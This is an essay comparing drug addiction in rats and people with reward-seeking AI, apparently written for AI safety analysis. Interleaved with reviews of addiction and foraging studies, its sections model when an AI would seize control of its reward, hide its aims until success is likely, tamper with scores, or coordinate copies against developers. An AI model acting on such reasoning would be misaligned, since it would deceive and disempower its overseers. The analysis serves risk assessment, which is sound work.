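Most drug experiments are a poor test of planning, because the rat makes the same response over and over. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, set a harder task. The cage held a wheel, a lever and a hole for the rat's nose. A second lever, which delivered cocaine, came out of the wall only after the rat had used the other devices in the right order. In one puzzle, the rat had to press the first lever four times, which set off a tone, and then turn the wheel twice. A fifth press, or a poke into the hole at the wrong moment, sent the rat back to the start. Solving the puzzle gave the rat five minutes with the cocaine lever, followed by a 25-minute break. The rat faced the same puzzle up to ten times a day, and got a new puzzle each day for 20 days.

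The rats did learn, making a larger share of correct responses late in the day than early on, though still only about 45%. They began each new day no better than the one before, so they hadn't found a single routine that worked for every puzzle. Over the weeks they worked faster, even though the puzzles got harder. By the end, 5 of the 15 rats that completed all the tests were in the top third on at least two of three measures of addiction: how hard they worked for cocaine, how much foot shock they put up with to get it, and how long they kept pressing when none came. Singer and colleagues concluded that a rat can develop something like addiction without its drug-seeking becoming a habit.

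One weakness is that the researchers never ran a devaluation test with cocaine. They did run one on 12 other rats that solved puzzles for sweet pellets, and those rats tried less hard after a big meal of pellets. Another is that the cocaine rats got help. If a rat hadn't solved the puzzle after 10 or 15 minutes, its next response brought out the cocaine lever anyway, so a rat that just kept fiddling with the devices would eventually have got its cocaine.

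Other rats are less flexible. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* reports that about 20% of rats kept working for cocaine despite foot shocks after 100 days of taking it, but not after 40 days. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* links such persistence to habit, although some of the rats that ignored the shocks were still pursuing a goal. So although the puzzle experiment shows that addicted rats can solve new problems, it doesn't show that they always do.

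The experiment also shows very little about planning for the distant future. The hardest puzzles took five or six responses, and the cocaine was available straight afterwards. When the researchers left out the tones for a day, the rats they tested nearly gave up, working no faster than they did during the breaks. The silence may have made them think they had made a mistake, but they seem to have needed a signal every few responses to keep going, which is very different from planning a month ahead.

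### The heroin user's working day

"Taking Care of Business", a 1969 paper by Edward Preble and John Casey, is the classic account of resourceful heroin users. They interviewed patients in the drug unit of Manhattan State Hospital and spent time with users in four poor areas of New York. Heroin was expensive and weak, so keeping up a habit took most of the day. A user had to raise the money, often by stealing and selling goods, and then find a dealer who sold decent heroin. The National Library of Medicine's *Seeking Pleasure, Managing Moods*, a guide for a history course, credits the article with overturning a picture of addicts as passive failures.

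Preble and Casey thought the daily work gave users a purpose that poor people, mostly from minorities, had trouble finding elsewhere. If they were right, some users had a reason not to want a free and permanent supply, because it would have ended that work. An AI might not share that reason.

Preble later helped to run a study of users' daily activities. *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users* (Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues, 1983) uses interviews with the 201 people in Harlem whose crimes Goldstein also drew on. The interviews covered 11,417 days of their lives. Daily heroin users consumed more than $17,000 worth of drugs a year. They committed nearly 1,000 major offences a year, counting every drug deal they took part in. They earned more of their drugs by running errands for the trade, such as steering buyers to sellers, than by selling directly.

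The same people spent only about $700 a year on shelter, and very few had an apartment of their own. This may reflect poverty and the risk of jail rather than a lack of interest in the future. They were living around the poverty line and had on average been arrested eight times and locked up three times, and people who expect to be jailed within months have little reason to sign a lease. The researchers had also recruited people who spent most of their time on the street and regularly committed crimes, so the sample would have missed most users with settled lives.

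Walters's *"Taking Care of Business" Updated* describes a later group of men who used heroin every day and spent most of their time getting money and connections. The people in these accounts could all plan, but nearly all the planning described is for the next purchase.

### How quickly future reward loses its value

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year. Psychologists call the fall in a reward's present value as it moves further into the future delay discounting. A simple formula fits people's choices fairly well:

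V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth now, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Someone who values $50 now and $75 in 25 days equally has a k of 0.02 per day, because 75 / (1 + 0.02 × 25) = 50.

In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) used choices of this kind to estimate k for 56 heroin users and 60 other people of similar age. Participants chose between an immediate reward of $11 to $80 and a reward of $25 to $85 delayed by a week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice as high as those of the other group.

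For example, k might be 0.01 per day for someone who doesn't use heroin and 0.02 for someone who does. These are made-up round numbers that keep the two-to-one ratio.

| Delay before receiving $100 | Worth now, k = 0.01 | Worth now, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $77 | $63 |
| 180 days | $36 | $22 |
| 365 days | $22 | $12 |

Heroin users are less patient, but they still care about next year. Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999), in *Discounting of delayed rewards in opioid-dependent outpatients*, found that they discount heroin more steeply than money. Experimenters can't easily hand out heroin, so this evidence comes mainly from answers about hypothetical deliveries. Madden and Begotka (2003) list similar results showing that problem drinkers and smokers also discount money steeply. But Kirby and Petry (2004), in *Heroin and cocaine abusers have higher discount rates for delayed rewards*,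 found that alcoholics discounted less steeply than people who used heroin or cocaine, so the effect of dependence differs between substances.

Madden and colleagues also found that this formula, which draws a curve called a hyperbola, fits opioid users' choices better than an exponential curve, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value every day. A hyperbola drops quickly at first and then flattens out, which makes people change their minds as the rewards get closer. If k is 0.05, $75 in 25 days is worth only $33 now, so the person takes $50 immediately. If both rewards are delayed by another 100 days, the $50 is worth $8.30 and the $75 is worth $10.30, so he would rather wait for the larger sum. He can therefore sincerely decide in January to wait until May for the $75, and then take the $50 in April.

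Any long campaign to control a drug supply would run into this problem, because the user would have to stick to the plan every time someone offered him some of the drug today.

### Is impatience enough to explain it?

Steep discounting doesn't necessarily make a secure supply worthless, because a permanent supply consists of many future doses. Suppose a user can get heroin four days in five, but by going without for a month could arrange a perfectly reliable source for about the next ten years. We can count a day's heroin today as 1 and add up the discounted value of each later day.

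With a k of 0.02, he loses about 19 from the month without heroin and gains about 38 from the extra reliability afterwards, so he should do it. With a k of 1, which means that tomorrow's heroin counts for half as much as today's, he loses about 3.2 and gains only about 1, so he should carry on as he is. These figures ignore the misery of withdrawal, which would make the loss larger in both cases. Impatience of the kind people show about money therefore wouldn't be enough to put him off. He would have to be much more impatient about heroin, and it is hard to say how many users are that impatient.

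Some evidence suggests that heroin users think mostly about the near future. In 1998 Nancy Petry, Warren Bickel and Martha Arnett asked heroin users and other people to finish a story about someone who wakes up and starts thinking about his future. The users' stories extended nine days ahead on average, compared with 4.7 years for the others. But people are able to consider more than what first comes to mind, and someone with a court date next week might well write about that even if he could plan further ahead.

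The gap between groups is smaller in ordinary discounting tests. A 2011 meta-analysis of several dozen studies by James MacKillop and colleagues found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between people with clinical addictions and controls. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person with the addiction would be the more impatient one roughly two times in three. Many addicts discount no more steeply than the average person, and they don't seem to try to overpower their dealers either.

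It is also unclear whether impatience leads to addiction or addiction leads to impatience. Madden and Begotka mention the idea that steep discounters are more likely to choose drugs, because a drug is a small reward now and its downsides come later. Janet Audrain-McGovern and colleagues followed American teenagers for several years and reported in 2009 that steep discounters were more likely to take up smoking, while smoking didn't appear to change their discounting. This supports impatience coming first. But Nicholas Simon and colleagues found in 2007 that rats given cocaine made more impatient choices months later, and Louis Giordano and colleagues found in 2002 that opioid-dependent patients discounted both heroin and money more steeply when mildly deprived of opioids.

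In 1999 Anne Line Bretteville-Jensen found that people who injected heroin or amphetamine discounted future money more steeply than people who had stopped, and that both groups discounted it more steeply than people who had never used these drugs. Comparisons with former users don't settle whether drug use causes steep discounting or results from it, because people may become more patient after they quit, or patient people may find it easier to quit. The influence probably runs in both directions.

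Steep discounting among addicts may arise because impatient people are more likely to start using drugs, or because drugs alter the brain in ways that make people impatient. Neither explanation makes it a result of wanting reward as such, so an AI that wanted reward just as intensely needn't be impatient. The deprivation result is the critics' best evidence here, since it suggests that urgent need itself can shorten a person's time horizon. But opioid withdrawal is a physical illness, and a machine waiting for its next reward has no obvious equivalent.

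### Discount factors and episodes

The formula for total reward in AI training often includes a discount factor, γ, which acts like impatience by making later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as one now. If γ is 0.999, it counts for about 90%. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A step might be one move in a game or one piece of a word, so we can't convert these figures into hours without knowing how long a step takes.

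This is exponential discounting, which doesn't cause the January-to-May problem. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that with exponential discounting, an AI at each step in an episode is willing to leave control to itself at the next step. An AI that adopted this kind of impatience would stick to its plans better than a person who was equally impatient on average.

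But γ describes how training scores a system. The system itself may not come to care about later rewards in the same proportions, for the reasons Turner gave about reward in general. Developers also commonly give language models a single reward at the end of a job. Every action in the job then shares that reward, so nothing is discounted within the episode.

A heroin user puts a low value on next year, but a system that wants only the current episode's reward puts no value on the next episode. If the episode lasts 200 steps and seizing control would take 1,000, the system gains nothing by trying, however much it wants reward. A system that wanted all future reward could treat those 1,000 steps as a small sacrifice for the reward that followed. Cotra's Alex is dangerous partly because it can gain enough, soon enough, to make the attempt worthwhile.

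The length of an episode is easy to misjudge. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, which may not match a single conversation or file of work. If developers reward an AI separately for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode, even if it immediately follows the work. Several conversations can also form one episode if developers score their combined result. If the AI treats its whole period of use as one episode, the limit gives little protection.

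An AI could also have a horizon shorter than its episode. Redwood Research describes a system that chooses each action only for the reward that training will credit to that action. Taking over the world in one action would be almost impossible, but different actions might cooperate, with early ones helping later ones seize the reward system in return for a share of the reward. In theory the later actions would have no reason to hand over that share, but once they had full control they would lose almost nothing by doing so, and even a slight inclination to do it might be enough. Each early action might also leave the risky part to the others, which is a free-rider problem. Redwood Research considers these obstacles too fragile to be much comfort, and sees cooperation between episodes as a serious concern too.

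### Would a reward-seeking AI look past its episode?

The main reason to expect a short horizon is that training doesn't reward anything beyond the episode. An AI that scored well to reach a goal years away would need extra reasoning to connect the two. If training doesn't require that reasoning, it may disappear or never develop. The simpler aim of scoring well now would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI trained on human approval might also pick up something like human impatience, since people often approve of whatever pleases them soon.

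Developers may lengthen the horizon without meaning to. They want systems that can run a project for weeks, and the obvious way to train one is to reward it for the whole project. They may also keep training a system while it is in use, so no episode is clearly the last.

Another worry is that an AI that thinks about its own goals may come to favor long-term ones. Unlike a goal that stops at the end of the episode, a long-term goal gives the AI a reason to pass that goal on to its later self. So if a system has mostly short-term aims and a small long-term one, Redwood Research thinks the long-term one is somewhat likely to prevail over time. Similarly, an AI that already has as much as it can get in the near future might start to act on a weak preference about the distant future, because it has nothing else left to improve. This is plausible, but nobody has much experience with systems that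 reflect on and revise their own aims.

Trying to remove reward-seeking could make the problem worse. An AI that cares only about the current episode will tend to reveal this, for instance by tampering with its score when that is easy. If developers train against every such case, they may produce a system that waits for a better chance, as Cotra expects of Alex. Redwood Research is especially concerned about what it calls influence-seekers, which want developers to keep using them and will give up some reward today to ensure it. Similarly, a patient who wants to keep taking methadone doses home may stay off heroin before a urine test.

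If ordinary training produces a reward-seeker at all, a current-episode reward-seeker therefore seems a reasonable guess, but it seems a worse guess for the systems left after developers had spent years training on longer jobs and removing those that openly misbehaved.

### How long a job AI can finish

None of this shows whether an AI could carry out a long plan. The best-known measurements come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a range of jobs, mostly in software, and gave the same jobs to AI models. It then estimated how long a job could take a person before a model's success rate fell to 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the answer was a little under an hour. The figure for the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models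 can finish considerably longer jobs.

The hour in METR's measure is how long the job takes a person, and the AI may be much quicker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails half its attempts at jobs of that length, and to succeed four times in five it would need jobs of only about 15 minutes. The jobs are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and often automatic scoring. But an AI taking control of a company's computers would have to deal with people trying to stop it.

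More importantly, these tests measure whether an AI can find the means to a reward. An AI that can finish a month's work on request may not care what happens the month after, just as the heroin users in Preble and Casey's study could solve a hard problem every day without providing for old age. But being able to do long tasks and caring about the future are connected in AI in a way they aren't in people, because training a system on month-long jobs usually means giving it month-long episodes.

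### What short horizons explain

A short planning horizon is a good explanation of why rats don't protect their supply of reward. Researchers typically measure rats' discounting of delayed rewards over seconds, and people's over weeks or months. Such a short horizon fits the behavior of the rats that starved themselves for brain stimulation. Rats may also fail to protect their supply because they know little about the experimenter and could do little to him. Olds's rats could remember the stimulation overnight, but that is much easier than planning for the next day's reward.

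The human case is more complicated because a short horizon also weakens the reasons for restraint. Someone who cared only about today would not fear prison or a dealer's revenge next week. If short horizons explained everything, we would expect many rash attempts to grab drugs and very few organised attempts to control the supply. The record somewhat fits this pattern, with David Laffer's pharmacy robbery as one example of a rash attempt.

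But short horizons explain only part of what addicts do, because there are too many exceptions. The Parkinson's patients who hoarded tablets were preparing for a decision that might be weeks away, and the Dutch users' unions kept up campaigns for years, yet neither group tried to dominate its suppliers. Either the attempt wasn't worth the risk, or they cared about other things, or both. Short horizons probably explain more about addicts who are in withdrawal or living from one purchase to the next, but they don't explain very much about the minority who plan ahead.

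The AI systems most like the rats want reward only for a single action or a short job. They would have little use for a long campaign to control their reward. They might also be reckless, because the current episode is their only chance at reward and they lose nothing they care about if someone catches them afterwards. Developers could expect to see fairly crude attempts to tamper with scores before they saw anything worse.

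Systems with very long episodes wouldn't share the rats' limitation, and neither would influence-seekers or an AI that wants every future press of Byrnes's button. Byrnes's AI keeps learning and has no last episode, so a threat to next year's presses gives it a reason to act now. Many addicts hold back because they don't look that far ahead, so their restraint is very little evidence of what such an AI would do.

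## Power over the supplier and the cost of taking control

A heroin user who plans years ahead will still leave his dealer alone if he expects to lose the fight, or if winning would do him more harm than good. He then behaves like a user who has no wish to control anybody. Much of the restraint seen in rats and addicts may therefore reflect only what they are able to do, though critics of the takeover argument treat it as evidence of what they want.

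### A simple model of the choice

Cotra's comparison between cooperating and revolting left out how long things take, so the version below includes time. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

Suppose a reward-seeker that cooperates with its supplier gets a reward of r every month, forever. If it controlled the supply, it would get a larger reward, R, every month. An attempt to seize control succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing from then on. Each month counts for γ times as much as the month before. Cooperation is then worth

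r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

and an attempt made now is worth pR / (1 − γ). Both have the same denominator, so the attempt pays when

p > r / R

If r is 0.5 and R is 1, the attempt is worth making only if it has a better than even chance of success. The discount factor γ has dropped out, so an impatient reward-seeker has the same threshold as a patient one. This holds even if the attempt takes years to prepare, provided the reward keeps coming in the meantime, because the reward-seeker collects that reward whether or not it later revolts.

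The answer changes if preparing means going without. If the reward-seeker gives up T months of reward first, the attempt pays only when

p > r / (Rγᵀ)

| Months without reward | Chance needed, γ = 0.99 | Chance needed, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.56 | over 1, so never |
| 24 | 0.64 | over 1, so never |

So impatience protects the supplier only when rebellion interrupts the reward. (The model also assumes that the future never ends, so it doesn't cover a system that wants only the current episode's reward.)

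A patient reward-seeker may also wait after an attempt to take control has become worthwhile, and the supplier would see only good behaviour in the meantime. Suppose the attempt has a 0.6 chance of success now but will have a 0.9 chance in two years. With γ at 0.99, cooperating forever is worth 50 and an attempt now is worth 60, but collecting the ordinary reward for two years and then making the attempt is worth about 81.

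### A rat, a heroin user and an AI

Olds's rats had almost no chance (p) of taking control, because they couldn't reach the switch or know that it existed. They also had little to gain, because a working lever already gave them about as much current as they could press for, and trying anything else meant they had to stop pressing. Even a rat that badly wanted control would have behaved the same way, so their behavior is almost no evidence of whether they wanted it.

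The street user is a better case for the critics, since he may be stronger than his dealer. But even a user with a 90% chance of winning a fight might have almost no chance of securing a lasting supply. A street dealer carries a limited stock, and the people further up the chain have no reason to keep delivering to a man who has overpowered their dealer.

Lying is much easier than taking control. In *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe "Dave", a composite of several patients Mir-Montazeri met as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. Dave has lost his home after arguments over heroin. He keeps coming back to his family in tears, asks for a few nights on the couch, and disappears with the money and anything else he can carry. Each time, the family believes he has changed. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner explain that Dave needs shelter and money from people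 who would refuse if they knew what he wanted, so he pretends to want what they want until he gets what he needs.

If a failed attempt still leaves some reward, f, as in Cotra's comparison, the threshold becomes (r − f) / (R − f). Suppose a successful lie raises Dave's reward from 0.5 to 0.6, and getting caught lowers it to 0.4. Then lying raises his expected reward if it works more than half the time. If his family forgives him every time, getting caught doesn't lower his reward, so lying is worthwhile at any chance of success. On this model, we would expect addicts to lie often and almost never overpower anyone, and that is roughly how they behave.

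By contrast, Cotra's imaginary AI, Alex, prepares for a revolt by doing the work that people ask for and reward. It gives up nothing while it prepares, so impatience wouldn't hold it back, and p could eventually be high.

It is less clear that R would be high, because somebody has to keep the power stations running and replace broken chips. If a revolt stopped that work, the AI would keep its reward only until the power or the chips failed, just as the man with the captive dealer has drugs only until the stock runs out. To avoid this, the AI would have to keep people working by persuasion or threats, or wait to revolt until machines could do the work. Its need for human workers may give developers a good deal of protection for a while, but that protection shrinks as they automate more of the economy.

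The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a different step. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe must also show that the agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks few people want that kind of power, and not just because they expect to fail.

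This is a good account of why most people with the means to rob don't do it, and it probably applies to many addicts. It gives less reason to expect restraint from an AI that wants only reward, because such an AI lacks Thorstad's reasons for leaving the bank alone. But he is right that someone has to argue that an AI would want only reward. The inequality can't show this, because it is based on the assumption that nothing except reward counts.

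How much power an AI has also affects whether it has reason to attack people. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* asked how, if an AI could wipe out humanity, any human could surprise it with a plan to switch it off. If nobody could, the AI would have little reason to kill anyone, though people would still have lost control of it.

### Animals that fight when it pays

Some animals fight hard over a resource at one time and ignore it at another. Brown explained this with the idea of economic defendability in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964). Natural selection favours aggressive competition for food, mates or nesting space when these are scarce and an animal can gain more than it loses by defending them. Defence takes time and energy, risks injury and means missing other opportunities.

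Brandt's cormorants, for example, get all their food from the sea. No bird can defend a patch of sea, so Brown argued that they wouldn't evolve feeding territories however fierce the competition for fish became. They do defend the few feet around their nests. Male sage grouse don't defend food either. Brown called their food supply "physically but not economically defendable", because in the breeding season there is plenty for everyone. But they fight until they bleed over small display grounds, where a few dominant males got 74% of the 174 matings that one researcher observed. Watching sage grouse only while they feed would therefore give a very wrong idea of how willing they are to fight.

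Frank Gill and Larry Wolf put numbers on the idea in 1975 with the golden-winged sunbird, a Kenyan nectar-feeder that weighs about 15 grams. The College of the Holy Cross's *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes, goes through their sums. Sitting costs the bird about 0.4 kilocalories an hour, foraging about 1.0, and chasing intruders about 3.0. The bird needs around 13 kilocalories a day. If V is the average amount of nectar in a flower, in microlitres (millionths of a litre), the hours it must spend foraging are

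T = 7.74 / V

Suppose undefended flowers hold 2 microlitres of nectar because many birds drink from them, and defended ones hold 3. A bird that defends its flowers then forages for 2.58 hours a day instead of 3.87, about 1.3 hours less. Sitting uses 0.6 kilocalories an hour less than foraging, so the bird can save about 0.78 kilocalories by sitting for that time. Defence uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so the saving is enough for 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, of defence a day. Gill and Wolf found that a typical territory took about 17 minutes a day to defend.

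If defence raises the nectar from 4 microlitres to 6, the proportional gain is the same, but the bird was already finding its food quickly and saves only 0.64 hours of foraging. That saves enough energy for only about 9 minutes of defence, which isn't enough. Sunbirds do stop defending flowers when nectar is plentiful.

The match between 17 and 18 minutes is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gill and Wolf estimated the energy costs from equations and from related species instead of measuring them in these birds. They also left out the risk of injury and acknowledged that the defended flowers may have been better to begin with.

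Gill and Wolf's later fieldwork, reported in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), supports the general pattern. They compared two seasons near Lake Naivasha. In 1973, a dry year with few flowers, some males defended territories fiercely and lost only about 8% of their nectar to other birds. In 1975, a wetter year, the birds mostly left the flowers undefended. Males without territories lost at least 36% of their nectar but still got 2.7 microlitres a flower. Gill and Wolf estimated that defence would have been worthwhile only if it raised this to between 4.0 and 5.5 microlitres, and that the flowers would have yielded only about 4.4 even without rivals, so the birds gave up a small gain at most.

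Hummingbirds adjust in a similar way. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes an experiment in which researchers covered half the flowers in a bird's territory with cloth, and the bird enlarged its territory.

These sunbirds fight other birds that want the same nectar, not a supplier that could decide to withhold it. They also don't calculate whether to fight. They inherited their tendencies from ancestors that had fought over flowers for countless generations, and the ones that fought at the right times left more young. An AI has no such history of successful takeovers, so it would have to work out for itself that a takeover was worthwhile, or generalize from much smaller successes. But a visitor to Lake Naivasha in 1975 could easily have concluded that sunbirds share flowers, which shows how little we can learn from peaceful behaviour when fighting wouldn't have been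 worthwhile.

### Doctors who can reach the drugs

Addicted doctors come closest to a human test of what happens when an addict has more power. They are educated, usually have money, and work near the drugs. Anaesthetists are the extreme case because they handle powerful opioids every day, often with little supervision.

An anaesthetist can take drugs without confronting anybody, by recording a full dose, giving the patient less and keeping the rest. Hospitals try to prevent this by having two people witness the disposal of leftovers, but much of the theft around surgery may still escape notice, according to *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* (Liu, Grothusen and Falk, 2024). *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics* (Knight, May and colleagues, 2022) also describes theft from hospitals and clinics as frequent and often undetected,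 though some of its authors work for a company that sells software to detect it.

The thefts tend to grow. According to *Addictive behaviors in anesthesiology*, a case report, the doctor becomes tolerant of the drug and takes more and more of it. He denies that he has a problem while his behaviour deteriorates, until somebody recognises the addiction. The report puts the risk of death at 10 to 15% over five to ten years.

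Access seems to affect which drugs people use more than how many people become addicted. *The opioid‐impaired provider* (2020) cites estimates that 8 to 15% of American healthcare professionals have a substance use disorder, about the same as in the general public, but that doctors and other prescribers take opioids at five to eight times the public's rate.

*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) provides the best evidence on what happens after someone discovers a doctor's addiction. It followed 904 doctors who had entered 16 American state programmes for addicted physicians between 1995 and 2001. About half had a problem mainly with alcohol and just over a third with opiates. Anaesthetists made up 10.9% of the group, but the results aren't broken down by specialty. On average the doctors had been misusing alcohol or drugs for five years,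 but they hadn't all hidden it throughout, since 17% had already been arrested for an alcohol or drug offence and 17% had been in treatment before.

Each doctor signed a contract. As long as he completed treatment and then stayed clean under monitoring, usually for five years, the programme took no further action against him. He phoned every working day to find out whether he had to give a urine sample. Staff watched about three-quarters of the samples being produced, and monitors could visit his workplace unannounced.

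Most of the doctors complied. Of the 802 whose outcomes McLellan and colleagues could establish, 647 completed the programme or had their contracts extended. Those 647 were tested about 94 times each over an average of 56 months, and 81% never tested positive. By comparison, 40 to 60% of ordinary patients relapse within six months of finishing treatment. Ordinary patients rarely get this much treatment or have a medical licence to lose, so the comparison doesn't prove that the monitoring made the difference. *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme* (Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar result in Canada, where 71 of 100 monitored doctors had no known relapse.

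Testing may also prevent some thefts from starting. *When Access Becomes Fatal* (2025) cites a long-running scheme of random urine tests for trainee anaesthetists, after which drug incidents stopped completely. Such incidents are rare in any one department, so part of the drop could be luck.

The doctors who resisted monitoring mostly tried to escape it. In the American study, 24 moved out of their state without contacting the programme, which McLellan and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to avoid supervision. Another 48 lost their licences after serious relapses, usually because they also refused treatment or monitoring. But 67 doctors who had completed their contracts asked for the monitoring to continue, mostly to guard against relapse. Like the woman who begged others to limit her access to her brain stimulator, these doctors wanted someone else to have power over them.

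These doctors' cases give the critics' view some support. The doctors were clever enough to plan and had years to do it, yet nothing in the study suggests that any of them tried to take over a hospital pharmacy or intimidate a licensing board. But official records wouldn't reliably show quiet pressure on a colleague, and they cover only doctors whose addictions were discovered.

The doctors' power was also much narrower than it looks. An anaesthetist can easily steal enough of the strong opioid fentanyl for the day, but he has no realistic way to control the hospital, the licensing board and the police. Since he can steal what he needs, he has little reason to try. The doctors' extra access therefore mostly led to more theft. A head of state with an addiction would have far more power, but it would be very hard to tell whether he was acting to protect his supply or to stay in office for other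 reasons.

The programmes also show that clever addicts will refrain from cheating when they are likely to be caught and have a lot to lose. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to control an AI through supervision. But this restraint depends on tests that work and a licensing board that the doctor can't overpower.

### Reward that weakens and reward that doesn't

Drugs also make many addicts less capable. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that an addict's mental decline limits the harm he can do, and that AI has no such limit by default. They find the comparison useful in other ways, because addicts gather resources and deceive people to reach their goal. But they note that addicts don't look for ways to become more intelligent, presumably because that is hard for a person, though it may be much easier for an AI.

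Mental decline can't be the whole explanation for addicts' restraint. The American doctors had misused alcohol or drugs for years, and many presumably treated patients for much of that time. Addiction does eventually limit what addicts can do, as the anaesthetists' deteriorating behaviour and death rate suggest. Brain stimulation limits rats almost immediately, because a rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour has no time for anything else.

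Reward wouldn't necessarily make an AI drowsy or keep it occupied. Unlike heroin, it can also build skills. If a model is rewarded for writing better software, training makes it better at that work.

This stops being true once the AI tampers with its reward. Many training methods compare each reward with the average and adjust the model according to the difference. If the AI sets every reward to 100, the average is also 100 and the difference is always zero, so the model stops learning but doesn't become less capable. If only some of its attempts to tamper succeed, those attempts score above average, and training makes it more likely to tamper.

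In a footnote, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner raise the idea of giving an AI less computing power as its accumulated reward rises. A system that had seized its reward would then become slower and easier to stop. But the rule would also slow a system that had earned its reward as intended, so it would be a poor way to run a useful machine. And a reward-seeker that understood the rule could keep its reward low until it had secured its computers.

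An AI with unlimited reward might instead do nothing. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* described two people whose only goal is to understand the brain. One obsessively reads neuroscience books, won't stop to eat or sleep, and dies after a couple of days. The other raises money, hires good staff, steals secrets from rivals and looks after his health, all because it helps him understand the brain. The participant thought an AI could turn out either way, depending on how people built and trained it.

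Olds's rats were clearly the obsessive kind, and an AI might be too. It could damage itself while modifying itself, or end up in a state where every action looks equally good. But as with Bach's contented superintelligence, this is likely only if the AI also stops foreseeing a shutdown. The program that records the reward can be entirely separate from the model that plans, so a very large reward needn't damage the AI's foresight.

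### Copies

An addict can't copy himself, so if he wants help against a supplier he has to pay or persuade other people and trust them not to talk. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 99% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Large conspiracies among addicts would therefore be hard to keep going even if many addicts wanted one.

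That calculation doesn't carry over to copies of one AI model. They share the same training and will often reach the same conclusion in similar situations, so either nearly all of them keep quiet or nearly all of them talk. If they would all keep quiet, adding copies provides more labour with little extra risk of betrayal. This could raise p far above what a human reward-seeker could achieve.

But identical copies of an AI needn't be allies. If each copy wants only its own reward, it has no direct interest in what the others receive and would rather let them take the risks. Developers could offer a large reward to any copy that informs on the rest, much as police offer an arrested user a lighter sentence for naming his dealer. A copy that wanted only reward should accept if it believed the offer and thought the plot to take control would probably fail anyway.

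Copies that care about reward for all of them would be more dangerous. If a revolt failed and only some copies were deleted, the others would keep earning reward, so failure would no longer mean zero reward. With r at 0.5, R at 1 and a reward of 0.3 after failure, the chance of success needed to make revolt worthwhile falls from 50% to about 29%. The danger therefore depends on whether a copy counts the other copies' reward as its own. We can't learn much about that from people's behaviour, because each person has only one body.

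Copying also helps the developers, because they can run thousands of tests on one copy and learn something about all the others, which no doctor can do with a patient. This advantage is smaller if the copies can distinguish tests from real use.

### What good behaviour under weakness shows

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a creature is dangerous, meaning that it would seize control if it could. While it is weak, it does nothing. If a dangerous creature would try anyway 1% of the time, the lack of an attempt should lower our estimate only from 50% to 49.7%. If a dangerous creature would be rash enough to try half the time, our estimate should fall to 33%.

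So we learn more from restraint in rash creatures than in careful ones. An addict in withdrawal who leaves his dealer alone is better evidence that reward-seekers will not fight for control than an AI that judges its chances well and leaves its developer alone. The more capable the AI, the less we learn from its restraint at a stage when it would still lose such a fight.

The critics' best answer is that there are millions of addicts and some of them have power. This rules out the simple claim that intense wanting is enough by itself to make people fight for control of their supply. But the addicts with the most power tend to have the least need to use it. A rich addict can buy the drug, and an anaesthetist already has opioids at hand. Few people have been desperate for a drug, able to gain lasting control of its supply, and unable to get it more easily.

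Small offences may be more revealing than the absence of large ones, because even a weak reward-seeker can often get away with them, as many addicts do. An AI that believed nobody was checking, and still never misled its graders when doing so was easy and highly rewarded, would be much better evidence of a harmless character than an AI that had never attempted a coup.

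## Whether a guaranteed supply removes the motive for control

An anaesthetist who can steal fentanyl whenever he likes has little reason to take over the hospital. A supplier could deliberately create the same situation by providing so much reward, so reliably, that control would add almost nothing. In the seize-or-cooperate model, this brings r close to R, so only a reward-seeker nearly certain of winning would try to seize control. This is the most hopeful reading of the comparison with addicts, and several countries have in effect tried guaranteeing the supply by prescribing heroin.

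### Heroin from a clinic

Switzerland began its heroin-assisted treatment programme in 1994 with about 1,000 heavy users and later expanded it to about 3,000. Patients must have been dependent on opioids for at least two years and have failed at least two other treatments, according to *Exploring why patients in heroin-assisted treatment are getting incarcerated*. They take the heroin at a clinic in front of staff, who also offer medical and social help.

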